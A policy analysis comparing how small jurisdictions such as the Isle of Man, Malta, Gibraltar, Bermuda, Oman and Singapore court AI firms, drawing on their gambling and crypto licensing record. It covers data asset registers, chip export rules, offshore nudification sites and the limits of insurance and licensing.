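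Being able to inspect a firm's owners made it harder for a criminal group to hide, but it did not make customers safe, as BlockFi and 888 showed. Uniq Group, King Gaming, Metagrow and Boldwood held gambling licences in Malta or the Isle of Man, which admitted small private companies, and the regulator later had reason to reject an owner of each. Gibraltar mostly licensed gambling companies whose owners were already well known. A regulator therefore needs both protections, because neither can replace the other.

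Transitional periods did the most damage to a jurisdiction's reputation. Malta's transitional period let companies advertise that they were based there before anyone had vetted their owners, and Curaçao's let companies get licences while questions were still open. Bermuda's test licence is a better way to let firms start early because it caps how much business they can do, although it didn't protect anyone from BlockFi, which skipped that stage.

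Movement of staff between government and industry doesn't separate the good outcomes from the bad. People held both kinds of role, or moved between them, on the Isle of Man, in Gibraltar and in Bermuda, with very different results. A ban might leave a small regulator with no one who understands the industry. The exception is the Manx inspector who, according to Bloomberg, kept inspecting King Gaming after it had offered him a job. Taking an inspector off a case when he applies to the firm would have almost no downside for the island.

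The record doesn't show that putting promotion and supervision under one minister led to worse outcomes. In Gibraltar, the minister who recruits gambling companies is also the licensing authority, and Gibraltar's licensees have been the soundest of the four jurisdictions'. Malta and Bermuda had separate financial regulators, yet their heads of government welcomed Binance and Arbitrade, respectively, before either firm had a licence. Separation protected the licensing decisions but not the public, who heard from the politicians first. Barring ministers from endorsing unlicensed firms would have helped more in both cases.

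Outside pressure often worked, though usually late. Foreign authorities exposed most of the serious cases, and after 2014 Britain's licensing rule added a second regulator to back up Gibraltar's. Cooperation between smaller centres can also work. The FATF describes how regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi together uncovered unlicensed activity and governance failures, which led to a cancelled registration and large penalties.

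Rules in a large market also have limits. The issuer of USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin, did not seek authorisation under MiCA, the EU's crypto law, so several exchanges stopped offering it to European users. Borri and Shakhnov (2026), in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, compared four exchanges with many EU users with ten that served mostly other places, over the 15 days before and after 1 April 2025. USDT trading fell by about 20% on the four relative to the ten. But across all 14 exchanges, USDC, its authorised rival, rose only from 17.7% to 18.2% of the two coins' combined trading. The EU changed what exchanges sold to its residents, but customers elsewhere still depended on whoever had licensed the exchange.

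## What small jurisdictions are offering AI firms

Gambling and crypto companies came to small jurisdictions mainly for a licence. Most countries let a company train or sell an AI model without one, so a small government that wants AI firms has to offer them something else. Singapore, with about six million people, and Argentina, with more than 45 million, are much larger than the Isle of Man, but they are trying to attract some of the same firms.

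| Jurisdiction | Offer | What it mainly sells | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man | A legal entity and public register for datasets | Legal certainty | Act passed in 2026, with detailed rules still in preparation that summer |
| Malta | Voluntary certificates for AI systems | Trust | Launched in 2019 |
| Gibraltar | A site for a large data centre | Land | Announced in 2025, with a first phase planned for 2027 |
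| Bermuda | A regulator's paper on AI in finance | Clearer rules for firms it already licenses | Discussion paper in 2025 |
| Oman | A special economic zone | Light rules and incentives | Royal decree in 2026 |
| Argentina | Light AI rules and companies run without humans | Light rules | Proposed in 2026 |
| Singapore | Stable government, published guidance and public money | Trust | Several AI companies have opened offices or laboratories |

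### The Isle of Man's data asset foundations

AI developers need training data, but most countries' laws do not treat a dataset as property. Copyright may protect some of the contents, and a contract binds only the people who sign it. A company that shares data with a partner can sue the partner for passing it on, but may have little claim against whoever receives it.

In spring 2026 the Manx parliament amended the island's Foundations Act 2011 to make some datasets property, and the amendment received Royal Assent in May. A foundation is a legal entity without shareholders, which a council runs for a stated purpose or for named beneficiaries. A data asset foundation holds a dataset, and a public register records what it holds. Strandskov (2026), in *Data Asset Foundation Regime*, the government's consultation paper, explains the procedure. For a shipping company that wants to license ten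 years of engine readings for AI training, it would go like this:

1. The company sets up a foundation and signs a document dedicating the data to it.
2. The foundation's council applies to the Data Asset Registrar, an official who records the data as a "provisional" asset and gives it a permanent identifier. The foundation has no property right yet.
3. An independent assurance provider, accredited for this work, checks the dataset against what the foundation has declared about it. The foundation must send the Registrar confirmation by a deadline, or the Registrar removes the entry.
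4. The Registrar marks the dataset as fully registered, and the foundation acquires a personal property right in it. It can then license the data, transfer it, or offer it to a lender as security.

The company could have licensed its readings by contract without any of this, but it gains a property right that a lender can take as security and an official record that a buyer can look up.

The right covers the registered collection but not the facts in it, so a rival that records the same kind of readings on its own ships can register those too, and both rights are valid. The register holds only a description of the data, and the Registrar does not check the data's quality. Registration does not change copyright or data protection law, so a foundation that registered a collection of other people's novels would not gain permission to use them.

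The right also comes from Manx law, so if a developer in California misuses a registered dataset, an American court will decide whether to recognise the right. Strandskov acknowledges that recognition abroad depends on each country's own law. The right therefore offers the most legal certainty on the island, where few AI developers are based.

### What the register would record about AI

Each dataset would get a label for how AI may use it, from AI-0 to AI-3. AI-0 forbids any AI use and requires technical measures to prevent it. AI-1 allows only the foundation's own internal analysis. AI-2 lets outside developers train on the data under a licence that should specify the type of model, the training method and any limits on its output. AI-3 allows general-purpose AI training on published terms. It also provides records of the data's origin in a format compatible with the EU's template for summarising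 training data, which could save developers some paperwork in Europe.

The label is one part of a longer classification. The paper combines four levels of sharing with three levels of sensitivity, then adds commercial purpose, AI use, regulated sector and where the data must be stored. This gives 5,760 possible profiles, though many would never occur. Of the 12 people and organisations that answered the consultation, one called the classification clear and practical, nine thought it workable with guidance and two found it too complex.

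These steps are not light-touch regulation. A company that keeps its training data in an ordinary database doesn't have to take any of them, and some respondents asked whether the scheme would just add compliance work.

### The Registrar and the checks

Under the paper's proposal, the Registrar would have to refuse data that was collected unlawfully or is under a binding deletion order, and any registration that would help launder money or evade sanctions. An applicant with personal data would have to show a lawful basis for processing it. These are sensible grounds, but the Registrar would mostly see declarations and hashes (short codes computed from a file that show whether it has changed). The assurance provider is best placed to notice a problem, but the applicant pays for the assurance, which creates the same conflict of interest that Malta's agents for crypto licences had.

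The paper suggests an easier route for small companies. A foundation with low-value, non-personal data that it uses only internally could vouch for its own data for 12 months. Strandskov saw that a company might abuse this by quickly getting a property right and then using it to sell the data for AI training. The proposal therefore bars such datasets from the AI-2 and AI-3 labels and from certificates of origin.

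The Registrar's independence is less secure. The Department for Enterprise appoints the Registrar, though it can remove the Registrar only for inability or unfitness. The department is also responsible for Digital Isle of Man, the agency that developed and promotes the regime. The agency's chief executive is Lyle Wraxall, the official who reportedly criticised the island's limits on Asian gambling investors. The agency also runs the island's National AI Office, according to an interview in New Digital Age. The paper recommends that nobody in government instruct the Registrar on individual decisions, and it proposes an advisory council, an independent review panel and appeals to the High Court. Whether the Registrar feels free to refuse the regime's first big customer will depend partly on which of these recommendations become law.

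### An early mover with unfinished rules

Tanya August-Phillips, who moved the bill in the upper chamber, told members that the Isle of Man "currently holds a clear early mover advantage", Isle of Man Today reported. The enterprise minister, Tim Johnston, promised "legal certainty around data as an asset", according to IT Brief UK. The consultation paper cites the island's record in online gambling as a reason to trust it with data assets, though the King Gaming reports may undermine that argument.

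When some respondents asked who would benefit from the data asset register, the Isle of Man Department for Enterprise replied cautiously in its *Data Asset Register and Data Asset Registrar White Paper Consultation* (2026) that the register's value would be "demonstrated through operation rather than asserted in advance". Eight of the 12 respondents found the framework clear, proportionate and workable, or mostly so, but 12 is a small number for a law meant to serve a global market.

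As of June 2026 a good deal was missing:

- The regulations had no deadline for full registration and no criteria for accrediting assurance providers. Respondents complained that no market of such providers existed. The department replied that the skills already existed in professional firms and only needed formal accreditation.
- Nobody had decided who would compensate a lender or buyer who lost money because of the Registrar's mistake.
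- The Information Commissioner asked how people could have their data erased when parts of the register are permanent. The Commissioner also warned that making datasets tradeable could encourage companies to collect and keep more personal data than they need. The department agreed, and promised to deal with erasure in the regulations and guidance.

The Isle of Man Department for Enterprise then consulted on fees from 16 July to 13 August and planned to publish the feedback within 12 weeks, by early November, according to its *Proposed Fee Framework for the Data Asset Register*. In the spring, the agency had expected the regime to be fully in operation before the end of 2026.

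The Isle of Man has been promoting data asset foundations while the rules for them are still being written. Wright (2026), a local critic, points out in *The Missing Clutch* that the agency Digital Isle of Man advertised the foundations in April as the answer to a leak of British medical records, before the law was in force. The agency had also just invited 16 health-technology companies to work with the island's health service, and Wright found that all of them stored data with American cloud companies. He supports the law but objects that these companies began work under ordinary contracts before it was in force.

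Those 16 came for a health programme. The pilot for data asset foundations has run since January with organisations from on and off the island. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firms launch 'Data Asset Foundation Knowledge Hub' for organisations* (2026) reports that MannBenham, a law firm, and Manavia, a trust company, set up a website to explain the regime. They are among the local advisers publicly promoting it, and they will earn fees if customers arrive. The government told Isle of Man Today that training datasets are still among the regime's "potential future applications", so the island hopes to attract AI developers but does not yet have them as customers.

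### Malta's certificates

Malta made its bid for AI companies in October 2019. The Government of Malta's *Launch of Malta's National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme* (2019) quotes Silvio Schembri, a junior minister, as saying that the country had won recognition as "The Blockchain Island" and should now do the same in AI. Less than five months later, Malta's financial regulator announced that it had never authorised the crypto exchange Binance.

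Malta's AI strategy set out 72 actions for 2019 to 2023 and aimed to make the country the "Ultimate AI Launchpad" by 2030, according to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *2019 strategy and vision*. The Authority, which parliament had created in 2018 to certify blockchain systems, would also certify AI. Its *Strategic pillars and enablers* describes Malta as a "first mover" and says a certificate would give developers "valuable recognition in the marketplace" for building their systems ethically and transparently. Its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) called the certification programme the world's first national programme of its kind.

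A developer that wants a certificate hires any systems auditor on the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's register. Certification is voluntary, as the Authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, said in an interview with Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, though he expected EU policy might change that. A voluntary certificate is worth paying for only if customers ask for it, and a bank in Frankfurt choosing an AI supplier has little reason to ask for a Maltese one.

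Some organisations do use the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's assurance schemes. The Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) recognises an AI pilot for utilities by Malta's own environment ministry. The letter is dated 16 April 2026, but the mark covers the whole calendar year, including the three and a half months before it was issued. Its recognition number is S1003, which would make it the third mark if the series began at 1001, but that is a guess and would not include certificates under the older scheme. A Maltese ministry is also easier to recruit than the foreign start-ups the strategy had in mind.

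Malta's AI certification programme still formally exists, and the OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) lists it among national AI initiatives. But in the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025*, the chairperson says the Authority has moved from its original focus on certification to a broader role. That role includes the country's first national high-performance computing facility. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI*, Brincat explains that the government saw AI as a new economic niche in 2019. It now puts more weight on teaching residents to use AI, with sessions in parish churches.

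The Authority's more consequential job is enforcing the EU's AI Act in Malta, which it now does alongside other bodies. *Malta Takes The Next Step In AI Regulation* (Gauci, 2025) describes the 2024 amendments to the Authority's founding law that prepared it to oversee AI. The Act gives Malta much less to offer firms than it had in crypto. A Maltese licence under MiCA lets an exchange operate in 30 countries, but the AI Act has no general licence that firms could use across the EU. It applies to anyone who sells an AI system there, wherever the seller is based, and the European Commission itself supervises the largest general-purpose models.

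### Gibraltar and Bermuda

Gibraltar's most prominent AI project is a proposed data centre. In June 2025 Pelagos Data Centres announced plans for a £1.8 billion, 250-megawatt site, to be built in five phases, with the first opening in late 2027. The price is about £45,000 for each resident of the territory. Even if Pelagos builds all of it, the AI companies renting the computers could keep their headquarters, staff and customers elsewhere, so Gibraltar would gain a data centre operator but perhaps no AI developers.

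Bermuda's regulator, the BMA, published a discussion paper in July 2025 on the responsible use of AI in financial services. It favours broad principles, applied in proportion to the risk, and holds a company's board responsible for the AI systems the company uses. The paper helps insurers, banks and crypto firms that already have a licence understand what their supervisor will expect, but it gives AI developers no particular reason to set up in Bermuda. Bermuda's efforts to attract technology firms are still mainly about digital money and involve Circle and Coinbase.

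### Oman and Argentina

Oman is offering something closer to the old special treatment. Royal Decree 50/2026 created an AI zone of about 104,000 square metres in Muscat Governorate. Companies there will get incentives, exemptions and more flexible regulation under the rules for special economic zones, according to Oman Observer's *Oman's artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion column. The zone is meant for semiconductors and robotics as well as software. The government wants the digital economy to grow from about 2% of GDP in 2021 to 10% by 2040.

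The column argues that Oman gains from starting slightly later than its neighbours because it can learn from them, but it also urges companies to come now because such places reward early movers. It names no company that has signed up, perhaps because the zone has only just been created.

Argentina's 2026 proposal combines light AI rules with a legal form for companies run without humans. Oman would relax some rules within a designated zone, whereas Argentina would change whether a company needs humans to run it. Argentina's offer is the boldest of the group and the least tested, since it is still a proposal.

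### Singapore

Singapore is the only place on the list that many AI companies are known to have come to. According to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026), OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024, and in May 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about US$234 million) and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory and Tencent has expanded, while Anthropic had only begun to advertise jobs there. Plaud, a San Francisco company that makes an AI notetaker, went from no staff in Singapore to about 100 in roughly a year.

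These companies opened branches in Singapore, and most kept their headquarters where they were. They came for customers, engineers and a convenient base for the rest of Asia. Many multinationals already run their Asian business from Singapore, so a company selling AI to businesses can meet its buyers there in person. An executive at a data company told Ang that some of his Chinese customers' researchers could not leave China without telling the government, so those customers needed a Singapore office with local staff.

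Singapore's guidance on AI is mostly voluntary, including a framework for AI agents from January 2026. The rules are therefore fairly light, but the government advertises the country's stability instead. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong conceded that some people find Singapore boring, and listed its advantages as being stable, predictable, reliable and trusted. Public support also includes 1 billion Singapore dollars for AI infrastructure and skills, and an AI business park due to open in 2028. A jurisdiction of 80,000 people could quickly copy Singapore's guidance, but it could not reproduce its universities or customer base.

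Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and get better access to foreign capital. That December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing moved to block the deal, and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it. It could claim jurisdiction because Manus still had enough of a presence in China. The US government can also restrict AI use in Singapore. In June 2026, Ang reports, it barred non-U.S. individuals from using Anthropic's Mythos model, and no Singaporean rule could have prevented this.

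## How far the gambling and crypto record applies to AI

Gambling and crypto firms were risky for the places that licensed them because the firms could move cheaply, a home licence helped them win customers abroad, those customers bore most of the losses, and a small regulator had to judge the firms. Some AI firms meet all four conditions, while others meet almost none.

### Which AI firms can move

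An online casino can change its legal home by forming a new company and renting new servers, but a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, needs huge amounts of advanced chips and electricity, as well as scarce researchers. In June 2026 US restrictions cut off access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, for a few weeks. Austria reportedly urged the EU to try to attract the company. In the opinion piece *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) doubts that moving would free Anthropic from US control. The United States controls about three quarters of the world's frontier computing power, and American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Anthropic could move its offices and staff to Vienna, but a government that controlled its chips or cloud services would still have power over it.

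A frontier developer could also leave its data centres in Texas and move only its holding company to Bermuda. This would be cheap and might save tax, but it would hardly change who regulates the models, because the main AI laws don't depend on where the developer is registered.

Firms that build on other people's models move far more easily. "Nudification" sites, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, are the clearest example. A New Jersey teenager has sued a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus, saying a classmate used a site called ClothOff on a photo of her at the beach. The defendants' location is likely to be the biggest obstacle to her case, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, because even serving them with court papers is hard. Meta has sued a Hong Kong company over similar apps, and Bellingcat's *Meta’s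 Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that 158 websites carry that company's name in public records. When San Francisco's city attorney sued over 16 such sites in 2024, most of the companies were in Estonia, according to heise online's *USA*.

None of these companies seems to have needed an AI licence. A small jurisdiction can therefore become home to a harmful AI firm just by registering it, without passing any AI law. Bermuda had the same problem in crypto with Arbitrade.

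Lawful AI firms can be mobile too. EverAI runs the companion app Candy.ai. In *How to Pitch the Company to Candidates*, a page for its recruiters, it claims 50 million users and nine-figure annual revenue on $10 million of seed funding. The directory NeuronFeed gives it an address in Malta, replacing earlier records that listed Cyprus. NeuronFeed also puts its registered users at only about 900,000 in 2025, so EverAI may count users differently. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse online, says EverAI joined in April 2026 as the first developer of AI companions to do so. Malta is more likely to attract a company like this than a frontier developer, and EverAI needed no special AI regime to come.

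Some firms that can move between jurisdictions still depend on a supplier that can see what they are doing. In 2026 Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026). Three in four profiles were AI, though the app advertised them all as human. A firm that downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run, has no such supplier watching it.

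Companies that AI agents run without staff, which Argentina has proposed to allow, could be the most mobile of all, because nobody would have to relocate and the software could run on rented computers anywhere. Small regulators also rely on people inside a company, such as the local official in the Isle of Man or the senior representative in Bermuda. With a company that has no staff, they could still examine the owner but would have nobody inside to question.

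### Laws that follow the customer

Britain began regulating online gambling by the customer's location only in 2014, but large jurisdictions have taken that approach to AI from the start. The EU's AI Act applies wherever the seller is based, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would still have to meet that deadline if it moved to the Isle of Man.

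An AI licence from a small jurisdiction would therefore add to the rules a firm faces in its main markets, so it can't do what a Maltese gambling licence did for a poker site in 2005. That removes much of the commercial reason for light-touch licensing, at least for firms that intend to obey the law where their customers live.

The EU's ban on nudification apps shows what happens with firms that don't. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). On the morning it took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis,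 *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic.

The only site that seemed to have closed came under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site on one day is very little evidence, but it fits the idea that a law based on the customer's location works best on firms that also have something to lose there. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps in China after a new rule in July 2026. All three have their main business there. Gibraltar's bookmakers similarly accepted Britain's 2014 law because they had British brands and customers to protect.

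Governments can act against offshore sites by putting pressure on the companies that connect them to customers. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal duty for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This could work, since Mantzarlis found that nudification sites rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. The 2006 American ban on gambling payments suggests it would work only partly, because PartyGaming left the market but PokerStars stayed.

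Authorities where victims live can also sue. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) reports the results of about a year's work, including a permanent injunction against one company and a $100,000 penalty. This is progress, but it is slow when one Hong Kong company can have 158 websites.

Open-weight models make enforcement even harder. Mantzarlis found at least two sites that send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that under the new EU rules, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. This is a sensible division of responsibility, but a regulator still has to find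 the person who made the change.

### American chip rules in foreign data centres

A country can also restrict AI firms abroad by controlling access to what they need. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not lawfully buy by renting access to them in a third country (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)).

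The rule requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

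- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
- Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- A data centre that switches to such customers later also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days to get one, or risk future restrictions.

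An installation of 760 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt. The data centre planned for Gibraltar is supposed to reach 250 megawatts, so it could cross the limit by renting less than half a percent of its capacity to Chinese companies. Gibraltar's own law would not change this. A Chinese group also couldn't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Bermuda, because the rule depends on where the parent company is headquartered. Guidance from May 2026 already applied the same test to chip shipments (BIS 2026).

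This rule goes further than a point-of-consumption rule, since neither the data centre nor its customer has to be in the United States. It works because so much of the world's AI depends on American chips, and gambling never had a comparable supplier. The rule protects American national security, but it would do nothing about a nudification site with 20 chips or a dangerous model from a company in a friendly country.

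### Refunds, insurance and withdrawn licences

When BlockFi failed, administrators could repay its customers because their losses were financial. A refund can also remedy some AI harms, such as when someone pays to talk to real people on a dating app and gets chatbots. But money cannot undo a death, and companion platforms settled five wrongful-death cases in a little over a year, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

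Many victims of AI firms were never their customers. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight women were online at the time. The sites' paying users got what they wanted, so segregated funds and refunds, the best protections in the gambling and crypto record, would not have helped the people in the pictures. A court can award damages and order a site to delete an image, but other people may already have copies.

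The most serious risks from advanced AI, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, would fall mostly on outsiders, and the damage could far exceed any company's assets. Suppose a developer has £50 million of its own and £100 million of insurance, and its model causes £10 billion of damage. The victims get 1.5p for each pound they lost. The insurance premium won't make the company careful enough either, because it reflects only 1% of the harm the company might cause. If the chance of this disaster is one in a thousand each year, the expected damage is £10 million a year, but an insurer that will pay at most £100 million needs to charge only about £100,000 for the risk, plus its costs.

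Compulsory insurance would still help with smaller harms, and Bermuda has an unusual advantage because its regulator has long experience with reinsurers. But reinsurers usually set prices using records of past disasters, and AI has few. They might refuse to cover the worst cases, though the government would at least learn something about the risk from their refusal.

Withdrawing a licence stops a model that the company runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, since people can keep using their copies. Even with a hosted service, withdrawal comes after the damage, as it did with King Gaming. AI licensing would therefore depend more on checks before release, the kind of check on which Malta fell short in its 2025 crypto authorisation.

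### What a small regulator would need

Gambling regulators can get much of their technical assurance from outside laboratories, which test whether a game is random and pays out as advertised. These are narrow questions with known answers. Judging an AI developer means testing how a model behaves with many kinds of user, what it can do with its safeguards removed, and whether thieves could copy it. For this, the regulator needs access to the model, secure computers and skilled staff, who could earn much more at the company they are examining.

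Even a simple app can be hard to test. Mantzarlis tried ten nudification sites with a photorealistic image of a person who does not exist, because using a real person's photo without consent would repeat the abuse. None rejected the image on content grounds, and six produced a nude for free. But the test couldn't show how the sites would treat a photo of a real person who had refused consent. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either a full view of how the sites process images or legal permission to test them with photos that volunteers donate.

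Germany's Federal Network Agency got more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Koever. The same number in Gibraltar would be one post for every 1,000 people. Small jurisdictions aren't the only ones starting from very little, though. Ireland's AI office was only five months old when the nudification ban took effect, even though many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

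Singapore shows how a small country can bring in outside expertise. *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* (Andrews) describes the country's programme for testing AI applications, which pairs companies with specialist testing firms and uses a framework that matches American and international standards. The bank Standard Chartered had an independent firm evaluate one of its applications this way. A jurisdiction with 80,000 people could adopt the framework and accept the same tests, but it would still need a few people who can read a test report and notice what the tester left out.

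*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to license several private regulators that would compete to oversee developers. Over time, lawmakers could judge these regulators by results, such as the number of incidents that injured people or damaged property. Curaçao's master licences were also private regulation, and they ended with thousands of operators that nobody had checked properly. The proposal improves on that system by allowing for targets, but counting incidents works badly for rare disasters. If a private regulator's clients have a combined 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

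### Whether governments will undercut one another

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's law journal article *AI regulation* (2025) describes AI regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates it, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. The nudification sites are at the evasion stage in Europe. Governments also compete across borders for AI companies, and companies exploit differences between national rules. The article argues that governments have to trade off this arbitrage against fragmentation, in which national rules differ so much that companies must adapt their products country by country or leave some markets.

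They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies. They also think President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move to the United States. If so, the main country offering light rules also has most of the chips, and a small jurisdiction can't attract frontier developers by offering even lighter rules.

Arbitrage looks more likely inside the EU. National authorities there run "regulatory sandboxes", where companies develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will look for the most favourable sandbox, and recommends that member states coordinate through the EU's AI Board. This resembles the dispute over Malta's fast crypto authorisations, though a place in a sandbox is worth less than a licence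 that covers 30 countries.

Competition between governments can do harm even when they don't weaken their rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, cites an older study on trade and pollution whose title contrasts a race to the bottom with being "stuck at the bottom". A small government that depends on AI firms might keep delaying new rules without ever weakening an existing one.

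The opposing case is that companies exaggerate the threat to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that safety oversight slows AI development so much that governments must give it up. It also disputes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and considers the idea of China as a "wild west" largely a myth. China's companion rule supports the point about China. The paper's claim that "regulatory clarity" is often a euphemism for minimal oversight is probably too cynical, given the evidence that countries with rules for token offerings attracted better projects.

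Small jurisdictions might also run experiments that larger ones copy. Singapore's minister for digital development hopes that its testing programme will produce informal standards that later become formal, and a February 2025 survey found 23 countries planning AI sandboxes (Andrews). Nobody has shown that they copied Singapore, and Malta's influence on EU crypto law is similarly hard to establish. An experiment is useful to others only if the government publishes what went wrong. The Isle of Man, which publishes enforcement cases, does this better than Bermuda, which supervises firms confidentially.

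Some of the pressure to release risky models has little to do with small governments. One of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thinks competition will push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is probable. This could happen even if every company stayed in California.

A race to the bottom among small jurisdictions requires firms that can move and that are affected by their home country's rules. Frontier developers can't easily move, and small app companies often ignore AI rules altogether. But app companies are affected by how easily they can register anonymously and whether their home country helps foreign courts and police reach them. Small jurisdictions could do real damage by competing on those terms.

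### Design choices and their costs

| Choice | Case that supports it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the real owner before registering an AI company, and give the name to foreign authorities quickly | King Gaming's owner hid behind a trust and layers of paperwork | Slower registration and fewer company fees |
| Stop ministers from promoting a firm that the regulator has not vetted | Binance in Malta and Arbitrade in Bermuda | Some lost publicity |
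| Enforce foreign judgments against local AI firms | Malta's Article 56A led to an EU infringement case | Firms that want a legal shield will go elsewhere |
| Make firms fix known problems before approval | Malta authorised a crypto firm with material issues unresolved | Losing the race to be first |
| Cap the number of users at first, even for a subsidiary of a famous company | BlockFi got a full licence on the day it incorporated in Bermuda | Large companies may refuse to come |
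| Let the regulator choose the tester and bill the firm | Malta's crypto applicants paid the agents who vouched for them | The regulator needs money in advance |
| Pay for supervision from general taxation | The Isle of Man's gambling regulator lost income as firms left | Residents pay to supervise firms with customers abroad |
| License only the AI uses that the regulator already understands | Gibraltar's crypto licensees were mostly exchanges and custodians, a business it could examine closely | Turning away famous developers |

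The first three choices should come before any AI licence, because they also cover firms that never apply for one. Checking owners is the most valuable of them and the hardest to do well. A registry can't interview every founder, but it could ask more questions of companies that offer AI image or companion services, and strike off those that give false answers. Honest small companies would have to fill in more forms, and some would register elsewhere.

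User caps need some adjusting for AI. A cap on a crypto custodian's customers limits the possible loss quite directly, but a nudification app with 200 users could harm thousands of people whose photographs are uploaded to it. The regulator would have to limit what the system can do as well as how many people use it. For an open-weight model, a cap has no effect once the company publishes the files, so the regulator would have to test the model before release or not intervene.

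A place like Gibraltar or Bermuda may do best to leave frontier models to larger regulators. Its own regulator could concentrate on how banks, insurers and gambling companies use AI, since it already inspects those companies and can tell when a system is harming their customers. The jurisdiction would miss out on the prestige of licensing a famous developer and on some new jobs.
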